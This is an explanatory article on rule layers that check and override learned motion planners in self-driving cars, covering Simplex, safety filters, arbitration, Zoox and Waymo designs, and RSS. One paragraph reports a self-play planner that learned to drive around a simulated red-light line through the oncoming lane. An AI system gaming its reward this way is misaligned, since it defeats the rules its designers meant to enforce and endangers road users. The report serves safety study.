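# Rule-Based Safety Overrides on Learned Motion Planners in Autonomous Driving

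## What is a learned planner, and why put rules on top of it?

Motion planning is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car will be over the next few seconds and how fast it will get there. For a long time, engineers wrote motion planners by hand. A learned planner is a model trained to make the same decision, using recordings of human driving or simulation. Many developers who put such a model in a car add a rule layer, which is separate software that checks the model's plan against explicit limits, such as no overlap with another vehicle and no crossing on red. The rule layer can change or replace the plan before the car acts on it.

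### From sensors to steering

A planner is one of the last steps in a self-driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software uses the data to identify nearby vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and the state of any traffic lights, while localization software finds the car's position on a map. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next. The planner combines all this with the route and outputs a trajectory, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. *Planning component design*, from the documentation of the open-source driving platform Autoware, describes a system of this kind. Some newer systems replace several of these steps with one neural network that produces a trajectory directly from camera images. A rule layer can check the output of these end-to-end models too, because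 it is still a trajectory.

A trajectory is a path with times attached. Two trajectories can follow the same line on the road, but one stops before a crosswalk and the other doesn't. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) defines a trajectory as a sequence of evenly spaced states, each containing the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Other systems store less. Autoware's trajectories usually cover ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. UniAD, an end-to-end model, returns six points half a second apart. Look (2026) compared it with textbook planners in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.

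A car follows only the start of most planned trajectories, because the planner keeps replacing them. Autoware's learned planner runs ten times a second by default. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller derives a series of control actions from the trajectory and carries out the first, and then the planner starts over from fresh sensor data. At ten cycles a second, the car follows about 1 percent of a ten-second trajectory. The rest still has some influence, since a plan that must end behind a stopped truck has to start braking early, but the first part matters most. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) points out that in nuPlan, a widely used planning simulator, the controller uses only the first two seconds. So a single bad trajectory may do little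 harm if good ones follow it, but a long run of slightly bad ones can take the car off the road.

### What hand-written planners cost

The simplest hand-written planners fit in one equation. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, sets the car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, d the gap to keep and a the acceleration limit. The exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. On an empty road, the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards d, the last term cancels the acceleration. An engineer picks the constants by hand.

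That rule follows a lane and keeps a distance, but it has no term for a pedestrian at the kerb. To handle more situations, Autoware's rule-based planner has separate modules for lane changes, parked vehicles, crosswalks, stop lines, traffic lights, people who might run into the road, and large vehicles that swing out of their lane on a narrow turn. A common alternative is to write a cost function that scores candidate trajectories for comfort, safety and progress, and to drive the one with the lowest cost. Vitelli and colleagues, who worked at Toyota's Woven Planet, argue that each new driving scenario then calls for new terms or new weights, which is expensive and transfers poorly to new cities. Negotiation is especially hard to code by hand. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* lists merging and giving way as manoeuvres that hand-coded stacks handle poorly, and notes that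 driving in London is very different from driving in Mumbai.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning replaces hand-tuning with examples of human driving. Developers record what the perception software reported at each moment and what the driver did next, then train a neural network to predict the driver's action from the perception data. Vitelli and colleagues did this with 300 hours of driving, penalising the network for any difference between its planned positions and the driver's, and for jerk and sharp curvature. *DriveMLP* (2026) still describes imitation as the dominant approach, because it scales well to large collections of human driving.

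A planner that learns by imitating human drivers has trouble with rare events. Drivers seldom come close to crashing, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do in the second before a crash. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) adds that such a planner gets no explicit signal about what is dangerous, and may respond unpredictably where examples run out. More data helps only up to a point. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) found that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation, and added synthetic disturbances of the human driving, including collisions and driving off the road. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the planner may also learn to do the same.

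The other problem would remain even if the recordings covered every kind of event. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training minimises error in the states the expert visited, but in deployment the learner's own small errors carry it into states the expert never visited. For example, a car that drifts thirty centimetres towards the kerb is in a position that appears in few recordings of human driving. The model is a little less accurate there, so the car drifts further.

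*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability ε per step in the states its expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average when it acts for itself over T steps. At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving gives T = 100. An error rate of one in ten thousand would then mean one mistake about every seventeen minutes if errors did not compound, and one every ten seconds in the worst case. Real driving is more forgiving than the worst case because most small errors are recoverable. The paper also proposes a remedy, DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged data. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow in proportion to T. For driving, this requires letting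 a half-trained planner get into dangerous situations, which is a good reason to do it in simulation.

This is also why the testing method matters. Open-loop replay runs a planner on recorded inputs and compares its trajectories with the human driver's, but the planner's output doesn't affect later inputs. In closed-loop simulation, the planner's output moves the simulated car, so an error at one step changes the inputs at the next.

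Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that scored 86 out of 100 on nuPlan's open-loop test and 54 in closed loop with reactive traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 and 77 on the same tests. In one scenario, the network's plans followed the lane the human driver had chosen, but its small errors accumulated until the simulated car left the road.

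### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning addresses the drift problem directly. The planner drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward for what happens, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. Because its own actions determine what comes next, the planner practices recovering from its mistakes.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a system built at Apple that used one network to control every moving vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator. The network trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres with no human driving data. The reward encouraged reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalised running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. The planner averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, but all the other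 road users in the simulator ran on copies of the same network.

What a planner learns also depends on the exact details of its reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller planners in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the entering lane and penalised cars for crossing it. One of their planners learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected by hand. They believe Gigaflow used much the same reward, yet it had very few red-light violations, and they have no explanation for the difference. Such behaviour may therefore be hard to predict from the reward alone.

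Lu and colleagues, at Waymo and Google, combined the two methods by training a planner to imitate more than 100,000 miles of driving and adding a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge. This cut failures on the hardest scenarios by over 38 percent compared with imitation alone, but most of the failures remained. Both kinds of training improve average performance over the situations they cover, but they don't guarantee safety at any particular junction. A collision penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee it either, because training weighs the penalty against progress.

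### Why checking is the easier half

One response would be to go back to writing planners by hand, and some benchmark results support this. In the scores *Look* collected for nuPlan's Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, scored 92.1, while Diffusion Planner, a leading imitation-trained model, scored 82.8. *Look* also ran sixteen textbook planners on the output of UniAD's perception in a photorealistic simulator. Nine outscored UniAD's learned planner, the best by 41.8 to 32.0. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps the rule-based planner as the default and offers the learned one as an option.

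These results warrant caution because nuPlan supplies perfect perception and a detailed map. *nuPlan-R* (2025) also found that rule-based planners score lower in a different, multi-agent simulation of reactive traffic. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, reached 90.6 on Val14 without hand-written planning rules. Hand-written planners have fallen behind mainly because they take more engineering effort and negotiate less well with other drivers, and benchmark scores measure little of either. Learned planners can score higher when combined with rules. A rule-based refinement step raises Diffusion Planner's score from 82.8 to 92.9, and *Mosaic* (2026) reports substantial gains of this sort across learned planners.

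The argument for splitting the work is that recognising a few clear faults in a trajectory takes much less engineering than producing a good one. To plan a left turn across traffic, a planner has to weigh waiting against going and comfort against progress, and guess whether the oncoming driver will slow down. To check the planned trajectory for collisions, a program places the car's outline at each planned position and every other road user's outline at its predicted position for the same instant, then tests for overlap. The same few lines of code work for a merge or a double-parked van. Vitelli and colleagues justify their own rule layer this way, arguing that balancing comfort, safety and progress by hand is very difficult, while writing down hard constraints such as obstacle avoidance is not.

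Learned planners do make mistakes this obvious. In one of Look's runs, UniAD's planner kept driving towards a stationary car twenty metres ahead and hit it after four seconds, while a textbook planner using the same perception output steered around it. Look also cites an earlier test in which a simple braking rule, applied to UniAD's detections, scored higher than UniAD's own planner. Autoware's designers also keep the checks separate so that they maintain a minimum level of safety when somebody changes the planner. This matters more for a learned planner than for a hand-written one, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation. Waymo also checks every proposed trajectory in a separate layer, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as AI-based.

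The division is not entirely clean. A check on positions is only as good as the perception and prediction that supply them. Even a complete hand-written planner, Look's best textbook planner, given the same perception, completed the route in only 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. A rejected trajectory must also be replaced, usually by a fallback such as braking in lane, and choosing a safe fallback brings back part of the planning problem that the checks were supposed to avoid. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) warns that filtering trajectories after the fact adds computation and can introduce its own failures in unfamiliar conditions.

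### Proposed and executed trajectories

A little notation keeps the two components apart. For planning cycle t, let xₜ stand for what the car perceives, including its own recent motion and the route. The learned planner π turns this into the proposed trajectory pₜ, and the rule layer R turns the proposal and the perception into the executed trajectory eₜ:

pₜ = π(xₜ)

eₜ = R(pₜ, xₜ)

An override is any cycle in which eₜ differs from pₜ, whether R replaces a left turn with an emergency stop or lowers the planned speed by one kilometre per hour. When the proposal passes every check, R normally returns it unchanged.

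The controller receives only the executed trajectory, eₜ, so a proposal that the rule layer replaces never moves the car. What the car perceives in the next cycle, xₜ₊₁, therefore depends on eₜ and on how other road users respond to it.

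## Where can a rule layer step in, and which designs are on the road?

The rule layer sits between the learned planner and the controller. Some designs replace a trajectory that fails a check, some adjust it until it passes, and others run on a separate computer with their own perception of the road. The design determines what the car does after a failed check and how much evidence of the failure remains. Emergency braking is easy to find in a log, but a speed reduction of a few kilometres per hour leaves almost no trace unless the log stores both the proposed and the executed trajectory.

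### The Simplex architecture

The basic idea is older than learned planners. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The paper divides a control system into a high-performance subsystem that is too complex to verify and a high-assurance subsystem that performs less well but that engineers can check rigorously. Sha called this arrangement Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

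*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct however bad the fast program is.

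One pass through a list can show whether it is sorted, but control commands can rarely be checked so conclusively. A Simplex monitor therefore runs an easier test of whether the simple controller could still recover after the system has carried out the command. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest without proof that they are correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

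In a car, the simple controller might only brake in lane. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. A truck stands 30 metres ahead, and the learned planner proposes to continue at the same speed. A check of the whole trajectory rejects this proposal because the car would hit the truck in two seconds. A Simplex monitor accepts it at first because, at ten planning cycles a second, the car covers only 1.5 metres before the next proposal and could still stop in the remaining 28.5. If the planner keeps proposing the same speed, the monitor intervenes after 0.7 seconds. Two rule layers can therefore log different numbers of overrides for the same planner.

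NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes similar last-moment logic. The software continually computes the road space and time that a safety procedure, such as hard braking, would occupy, and starts the procedure just before that region meets an obstacle. NVIDIA acknowledges that a car relying on this constraint alone would be uncomfortable to ride in. The constraint is meant to guarantee safety while leaving the main planner as free as possible.

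Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, and the simple software runs on time and works correctly during any fault the designers have planned for. A rule layer must therefore keep working when the learned planner crashes, hangs or fills the computer's memory.

### Reject and replace

The plainest way to apply this to a learned planner is to check each proposed trajectory and keep a set of alternatives ready. With pₜ for the proposal and eₜ for the executed trajectory, as before, the rule is:

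eₜ = pₜ, if pₜ passes every check

eₜ = the safe candidate c with the smallest d(c, pₜ), otherwise

Here d is the distance between two trajectories, for example the average distance between their positions at the same instants. Vitelli and colleagues built SafetyNet on this principle.

The rule layer chooses the safe candidate closest to the rejected proposal because that proposal may still be mostly right. Suppose the learned planner proposes to pull out around a double-parked van, and the check finds that the car would meet an oncoming cyclist. One candidate follows the same path two seconds later, another stops behind the van and stays there, and a third brakes as hard as possible. All three are safe, but the delayed pass is closest to the proposal and gets the passenger past the van.

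The safe trajectory nearest to an unsafe one often only just passes the safety check, so a small error in the cyclist's estimated position can matter. The set of candidates is also finite, and if none of them passes, the layer needs a last resort, which is usually braking.

Autoware has a related mechanism in its public code. Its learned planner can produce several candidate trajectories in a cycle, and a library of validators rejects those that exceed vehicle limits, cross prohibited map boundaries, or violate traffic light or crosswalk rules. A selector then chooses from the remaining candidates. Autoware 2.0.0 doesn't launch the validator library, so the code documents a design but isn't evidence of a deployed safety layer.

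If the software logs both the planner's trajectory and its replacement, along with the reason for the rejection, an analyst can count the rejections, sort them by cause and replay them. When a planner offers several candidates, the log also needs their original ranking. The ranking shows whether the rule layer overrode the planner's first choice or only removed a candidate ranked last, which doesn't affect the drive. If the log holds only the executed trajectory, it shows the car in the example waiting behind a van, but not that a rule overrode the planner.

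### Arbitration between several planners

Arbitration starts with several planners, any of which may be learned. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, extend an open-source framework called an arbitration graph. Each planner in their driving example handles one manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing to the left lane or parking. Code called an arbitrator then chooses among them in each cycle:

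1. It drops the planners that don't apply, such as a left lane change where there is no lane to the left.
2. It ranks the others, for example by a fixed priority or by cost.
3. It requests a trajectory from the highest-ranked planner and runs a verifier on it.
4. If the trajectory passes, the car drives it. Otherwise the arbitrator moves to the next planner.

When every ordinary manoeuvre fails, the car can continue with its last planned trajectory, which still covers the next few seconds. If that is no longer safe, it can follow a fail-safe trajectory prepared in advance. The last resort is an emergency stop, which the verifier doesn't check because the car must always have something to execute. Spieker and colleagues therefore require the stop to be simple and deterministic, and to work without knowledge of the surroundings.

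The verifier requires each planner to supply two trajectories, the one it intends and a fail-safe alternative. The intended trajectory must respect the car's physical limits and the traffic rules, but the verifier doesn't directly test it for collisions. The fail-safe trajectory must stay clear of everywhere that other road users could be under worst-case assumptions. A car may therefore drive past a vehicle that could in theory swerve into it, as long as it has a valid fail-safe trajectory. This is close to the Simplex test, except that each planner supplies its own recovery plan.

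To test this, the researchers simulated a lane change and deliberately made the lane-change planner too optimistic. Without the verifier, the car selected a lane change at 1.9 seconds and collided with a fast vehicle in the target lane at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, the arbitrator rejected the lane change and chose lane following, and the car slowed down until the other vehicle had passed. The test used one handmade scenario with a planted fault, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how many crashes it would prevent in traffic.

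The framework also allows for planners whose output varies between runs, so a second copy may find a safe trajectory where the first failed. Designers can also rank an experimental learned planner above a conservative hand-written one. The car then follows the learned planner's trajectory whenever it passes, and otherwise falls back on the hand-written planner, losing some performance but not having to stop.

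Arbitration can hide a bad proposal. In the simulated lane change, the car stayed in its lane and slowed smoothly, so a recording of its movements doesn't show that one of its planners had proposed a trajectory that would have caused a collision. To preserve that information, the arbitrator has to store each trajectory it rejects and the verifier's reason. Even then the record is incomplete, because the arbitrator stops at the first trajectory that passes and never requests one from the planners further down the list.

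### The smallest correction

A rule layer can also keep the learned planner's proposal and change it only as much as necessary. Control engineers call this a safety filter, though the term also covers layers that replace the proposal. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. It distinguishes filters that replace an unsafe action from filters that project it, or move it to the nearest action that satisfies the constraints.

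These filters usually work on the next action (an acceleration and a steering angle) instead of the whole trajectory. If uₚ is the action that the proposed trajectory calls for, the filter solves

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − uₚ‖², subject to g(x, u) ≥ 0

where x is the current state of the car and its surroundings, and g is a constraint that is non-negative for every permitted action. If uₚ already meets the constraint, the minimum is zero and the action passes through unchanged. The difficulty lies in finding a suitable g. It isn't enough to forbid a collision in the next tenth of a second, because by the time an action breaks that rule, no action may be left that keeps it.

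**Control barrier functions** are one solution. An engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the car is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but never faster than in proportion to what is left of it. Starting from a positive value h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−γt) and so never falls below zero.

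The stopped truck gives a simple example. Let s be the gap to the truck, v the car's speed and b its maximum braking. A natural choice is h = s − v²/2b, the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now. Working out how h changes with the car's acceleration a turns the requirement into a limit:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 15, b = 6 and γ = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared when the truck is 40 metres away. At 30 metres it must brake at 1.5 or harder, and at 18.75 metres, where h reaches zero, it must brake at the full 6. If the planner keeps proposing a constant speed, the filter begins to slow the car at 33.75 metres, well before a last-moment system would. With a smaller γ, the filter starts earlier.

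The guarantee depends on accurate numbers. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the stopping distance is about 28 metres, and the filter will let the car come too close. It is easy to write down h for a truck in a straight lane, but at a junction with cyclists, parked vans and a bus pulling out, engineers may struggle to find an h that covers every danger and still leaves the car a permitted action.

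**Predictive safety filters** avoid the need for such a formula by searching for a way out in every cycle. The filter looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N that keeps the first action as close as possible to the proposal:

minimise ‖u₀ − uₚ‖²

The predicted states must follow a model of the car's motion and satisfy the safety constraints at every step. The last state must also lie in a set of states where the car can remain safely, for instance at a standstill clear of the junction. The car carries out only the first action, u₀, and the filter stores the rest as a backup. If the filter finds no solution in the next cycle, the car follows the stored actions. A car with such a filter would enter a junction only if the filter could find a sequence of actions that got it out again or stopped it somewhere acceptable. The computer must solve this optimisation problem several times a second,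 using predictions of other road users that may be wrong.

Either filter can map many proposals to one result. At 30 metres from the truck, proposals to accelerate at 1 m/s², hold the speed, or brake gently at 1 m/s² all become braking at 1.5 m/s². Cao and colleagues worry about this for training, since a planner that learns through a filter learns little about which of its unsafe actions were worse. Anyone reading the logs has the same problem, because the executed action alone doesn't show whether the planner was slightly too fast or about to drive into the truck. The corrections are also small and frequent, so a log that records only large interventions will miss most of them.

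AutoSafe, a proposed design, blends the learned action with a safe one. It executes (1 − λ) times the learned action plus λ times the safe action, where λ rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a physical cart that balances a pole, not on a car. Blending makes the transition smoother, but on a road the average of two good actions can be a bad one. For example, averaging steering left of an obstacle with steering right of it can send the car into the obstacle. Because λ may be slightly above zero for much of a drive, counting overrides would be of little use without also measuring their size.

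### A separate collision-avoidance system

A rule layer that uses the same perception software as the planner can miss the same pedestrian. A parallel collision-avoidance system detects obstacles independently. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes such a system. In this design, a primary system uses machine learning to interpret the scene and produce trajectories, and a secondary system with its own processors selects which trajectory reaches the controller.

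The secondary system first checks that a trajectory is recent, that it starts from somewhere near the car's actual position, and that it stays within the car's steering and acceleration limits. It then detects objects and predicts their movements itself, and tests whether the car and an object would be in the same place at about the same time. The choice of trajectory follows a fixed order:

1. The car follows the primary trajectory if it is free of collisions, or if the predicted collision is still far enough away.
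2. If a collision is imminent, the car follows a contingent trajectory, which the primary system supplies in the same cycle and which might bring the car to a gentle stop.
3. If that also leads to a collision, the secondary system makes a trajectory of its own, such as a harder stop along the same path.
4. If no valid trajectory remains, the car brakes at the maximum rate, and may tighten the seatbelts in advance.

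A count of overridden planning cycles could understate or exaggerate the planner's faults. When a collision lies some way in the future, the secondary system can warn the primary system, which may then revise its trajectory. If the revised trajectory passes, no override occurs and the count misses the original fault. The secondary system can also keep the car on a fallback trajectory until somebody, such as a remote operator, releases it, so one bad proposal could produce an override that lasts for hundreds of cycles. A useful log would keep every proposal, every warning and the result of the secondary system's check on each trajectory.

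The separation can also be partial. King and colleagues allow the secondary system to use some or all of the primary system's sensor data, and similar or different methods. In some versions it uses no neural networks and relies on older tracking methods such as Kalman filters, which estimate an object's motion from a series of noisy measurements. The abstract of another Zoox patent application, *Collision Avoidance Perception System* (European Patent Office, 2022), describes a secondary perception component that may consist of machine-learned models. "Separate" can therefore mean anything from different software on shared sensors to different methods on different sensors.

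Autoware plans a similar system called Safety Guardian. It would compare the output of an end-to-end driving model, perhaps one that relies on cameras, with obstacles detected by lidar and radar, which may still work in fog or darkness. Autoware 2.0.0 does not include this system.

Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, is a simpler, related design. It detects an obstacle that the car may hit and applies the brakes, without needing access to the planned trajectory. The log of a braking event shows that the car came close to a collision, but not necessarily what the planner was about to do.

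### Two complete stacks and a switch

The most expensive design runs two full software stacks, each covering everything from perception to planning. One is learned end to end, and the other is built from conventional modules that engineers can test one by one. Either can drive the car, and a switch chooses between them. This design resembles the Boeing 777 more than the others do because its backup can continue the journey, whereas a collision checker can only brake or swerve.

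The switch might check the learned trajectory against the conventional stack's perception, or compare the two trajectories and use the conventional one when they differ too much. Only the first rule needs a definition of safety, but the second would override many safe proposals, because two good drivers often disagree about when to merge. Switching in the middle of a manoeuvre is also awkward, because the conventional stack may have to finish a tight merge that it would never have started.

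In principle, two stacks leave the richest record, with two trajectories for every cycle and the reason for each choice, but only while both keep running. If the learned stack goes idle after a switch, its proposals stop just when an investigator would most want to see them. If it keeps running in the background, it plans from positions the vehicle reached under the other stack's control.

### What Waymo and Zoox have disclosed

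For cars on public roads, most of the evidence comes from blog posts, patents and product pages. These can show that a company has chosen a design, or at least claims to have, but they rarely contain enough detail for an outsider to judge how well the design works.

Waymo stated in its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that the car has a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from its generative model. The post also describes the larger model on which Waymo bases its onboard software. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws maps, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation".

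In August 2026 Waymo described an AI-based layer, which it called independent, that checks trajectories against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and acts as a hard backstop when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo didn't explain what the car does in those cases. It might take the next candidate, correct the trajectory or brake, and each response would leave a different record.

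Waymo's layer is hard to classify from the two posts. It enforces explicit limits, as a rule layer does, but learned components appear to help decide whether a trajectory breaks them. If the model that generates the trajectories also supplies the signals for validating them, a mistake in that model could affect both the trajectories and their validation. Waymo may have other safeguards against this, such as a second source of obstacle detections, but neither post describes one. Waymo calls the layer "independent", but there is little public detail to support that. Waymo has consistently made the more specific claim that the layer exists and checks every trajectory.

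Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the August post, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Waymo operates a far larger driverless service than most of its competitors and says it has tried such systems, so his opinion deserves some weight. But Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize the approach, which Axios attributes to Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and it published no test results with the claim.

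Zoox's August 2026 safety case describes an extra layer of collision checking alongside the main driving software, according to the company's own summary in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*. This layer uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether the planned trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. According to a job posting, Climatebase's *Director Collision Avoidance System*, the team's algorithms take in lidar, radar, camera and long-wave infrared data and connect to the main AI's planned trajectory.

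The safety case, the advertisement and the patent applications are consistent with one another, so Zoox's cars very likely have a separate collision checker. They don't prove that the checker follows the order of fallbacks in the patent, since companies patent many variants that they never use. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the safety case reflects the company's own methods and assumptions, not independent certification. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), Zoox published neither its fleet's current safety figure nor a definition of "significantly safer" than a human driver. Three weeks earlier, Zoox had recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars because one of them had missed thick smoke and entered the scene of a fire.

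### GM, NVIDIA, Wayve and Tesla

GM's account is closer to a plan, since it mentions no car that already runs the system. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at the company, describes an architecture in which guardrails act directly on trajectories to enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins. Perception components turn the neural network's internal data into human-readable tracked objects and maps, which both the trajectory generator and the guardrails can use. The guardrails may therefore share the planner's perception, unlike Zoox's collision checker. Agarwal expects one system to serve everything from basic driver assistance to driverless private cars.

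NVIDIA sells the two-stack design. The product page for its DRIVE AV software describes a safety-certified perception and planning stack paired with an end-to-end stack, which runs Alpamayo, a model that combines images, language and driving actions. NVIDIA doesn't explain there how the car chooses between the stacks, or name the standard behind "safety-certified". It says the new Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with the software, with a US launch of "Level 2++" driving planned for later in the year. "Level 2++" is a marketing extension of Level 2 on the SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. At Level 2, a human driver must supervise at all times. The CLA is good evidence that the two-stack software has reached a production model, but not that switching between the stacks can keep a car safe without a driver.

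In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British driving software developer Wayve, agreed that at a very simple level its system is one large neural network between the sensors and the car's motion. He added that more data alone won't eliminate errors, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe while remaining end-to-end. He didn't give a design for achieving this in the interview. His comments are compatible with a rule layer but don't establish that Wayve uses one.

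Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence submitted to European regulators, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. The document is more informative than an advertisement, though Tesla wrote it to win approval. It argues that the network's trajectory comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization" and is incompatible with traditional rule-based regulations. The safeguards Tesla lists around the network include driver monitoring, context-dependent system limits, driver education and on-screen warnings. Tesla doesn't list a separate check of each trajectory, but the software may still have one.

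Tesla does report how often automatic emergency braking activates while its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system is in use. In North America, it activated 74 to 84 percent less often per mile than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla cautions that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and drivers choose when to turn the system on. The figures also depend on the driver, because if an attentive driver brakes first, the emergency system may never activate and the planner's mistake won't be counted.

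## How does a rule layer decide that a trajectory is unsafe?

Most rule layers run several checks on each trajectory and reject it if it fails any of them. The simplest checks need only the trajectory and a few facts about the car. Harder ones also need a map, a forecast of what other road users will do, or an exact version of a loosely worded traffic law. The results of harder checks depend more on assumptions that engineers choose.

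### Physical limits and road edges

A neural network can output a trajectory that no car could follow, so it makes sense for a rule layer to check first whether the trajectory is physically feasible. On a bend, a car's sideways acceleration is v²κ, where v is its speed and κ is the curvature of its path (one divided by the radius). With a radius of 20 metres, this is 3.2 m/s² at 8 m/s. At 15 m/s it is 11.25 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can hold even on dry asphalt. The rule layer computes this acceleration at every point of the trajectory and compares it with a limit.

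The rule layer does the same for acceleration, braking and jerk. If the planned braking rises from zero to 4 m/s² in a tenth of a second, the jerk is 40 m/s³, far beyond what passengers find comfortable. But engineers can't set the jerk limit for comfort, because the layer would then reject emergency stops.

To check the road edges, the software places the car's outline at each planned position and tests whether any part of it leaves the drivable area. The car will also stray from the trajectory, and in a violent swerve it can stray by more than a metre. Althoff and Dolan (2014) point out in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* that a fixed safety margin of that size would stop the car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles. They instead compute how far the car could stray on each trajectory, given wind, rough roads and sensor noise,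 and they tried the method on a Cadillac at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Collisions, time to collision and headway

The collision check needs time steps short enough to catch brief overlaps. At 15 m/s, a crossing car moves 7.5 metres in half a second, so a program that compares positions only every half second can miss a collision.

A trajectory can also pass this check by a very small margin, so engineers add measures of how close the car comes to a collision. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Headway is the same gap divided by the car's own speed.

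Time to collision and headway each miss some dangerous situations. If two cars travel at 20 m/s with 10 metres between them, the gap isn't closing, so there is no finite time to collision, but the headway is only half a second. If a car at 20 m/s is 40 metres from a stationary one, its headway is two seconds, which would be fine in moving traffic, but the car needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s².

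### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A better minimum distance takes account of both speeds, the response time and the braking of both cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived one at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It is the core of their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They consider a bad but reasonable case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes less hard. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

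d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max: the hardest braking it allows for in the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

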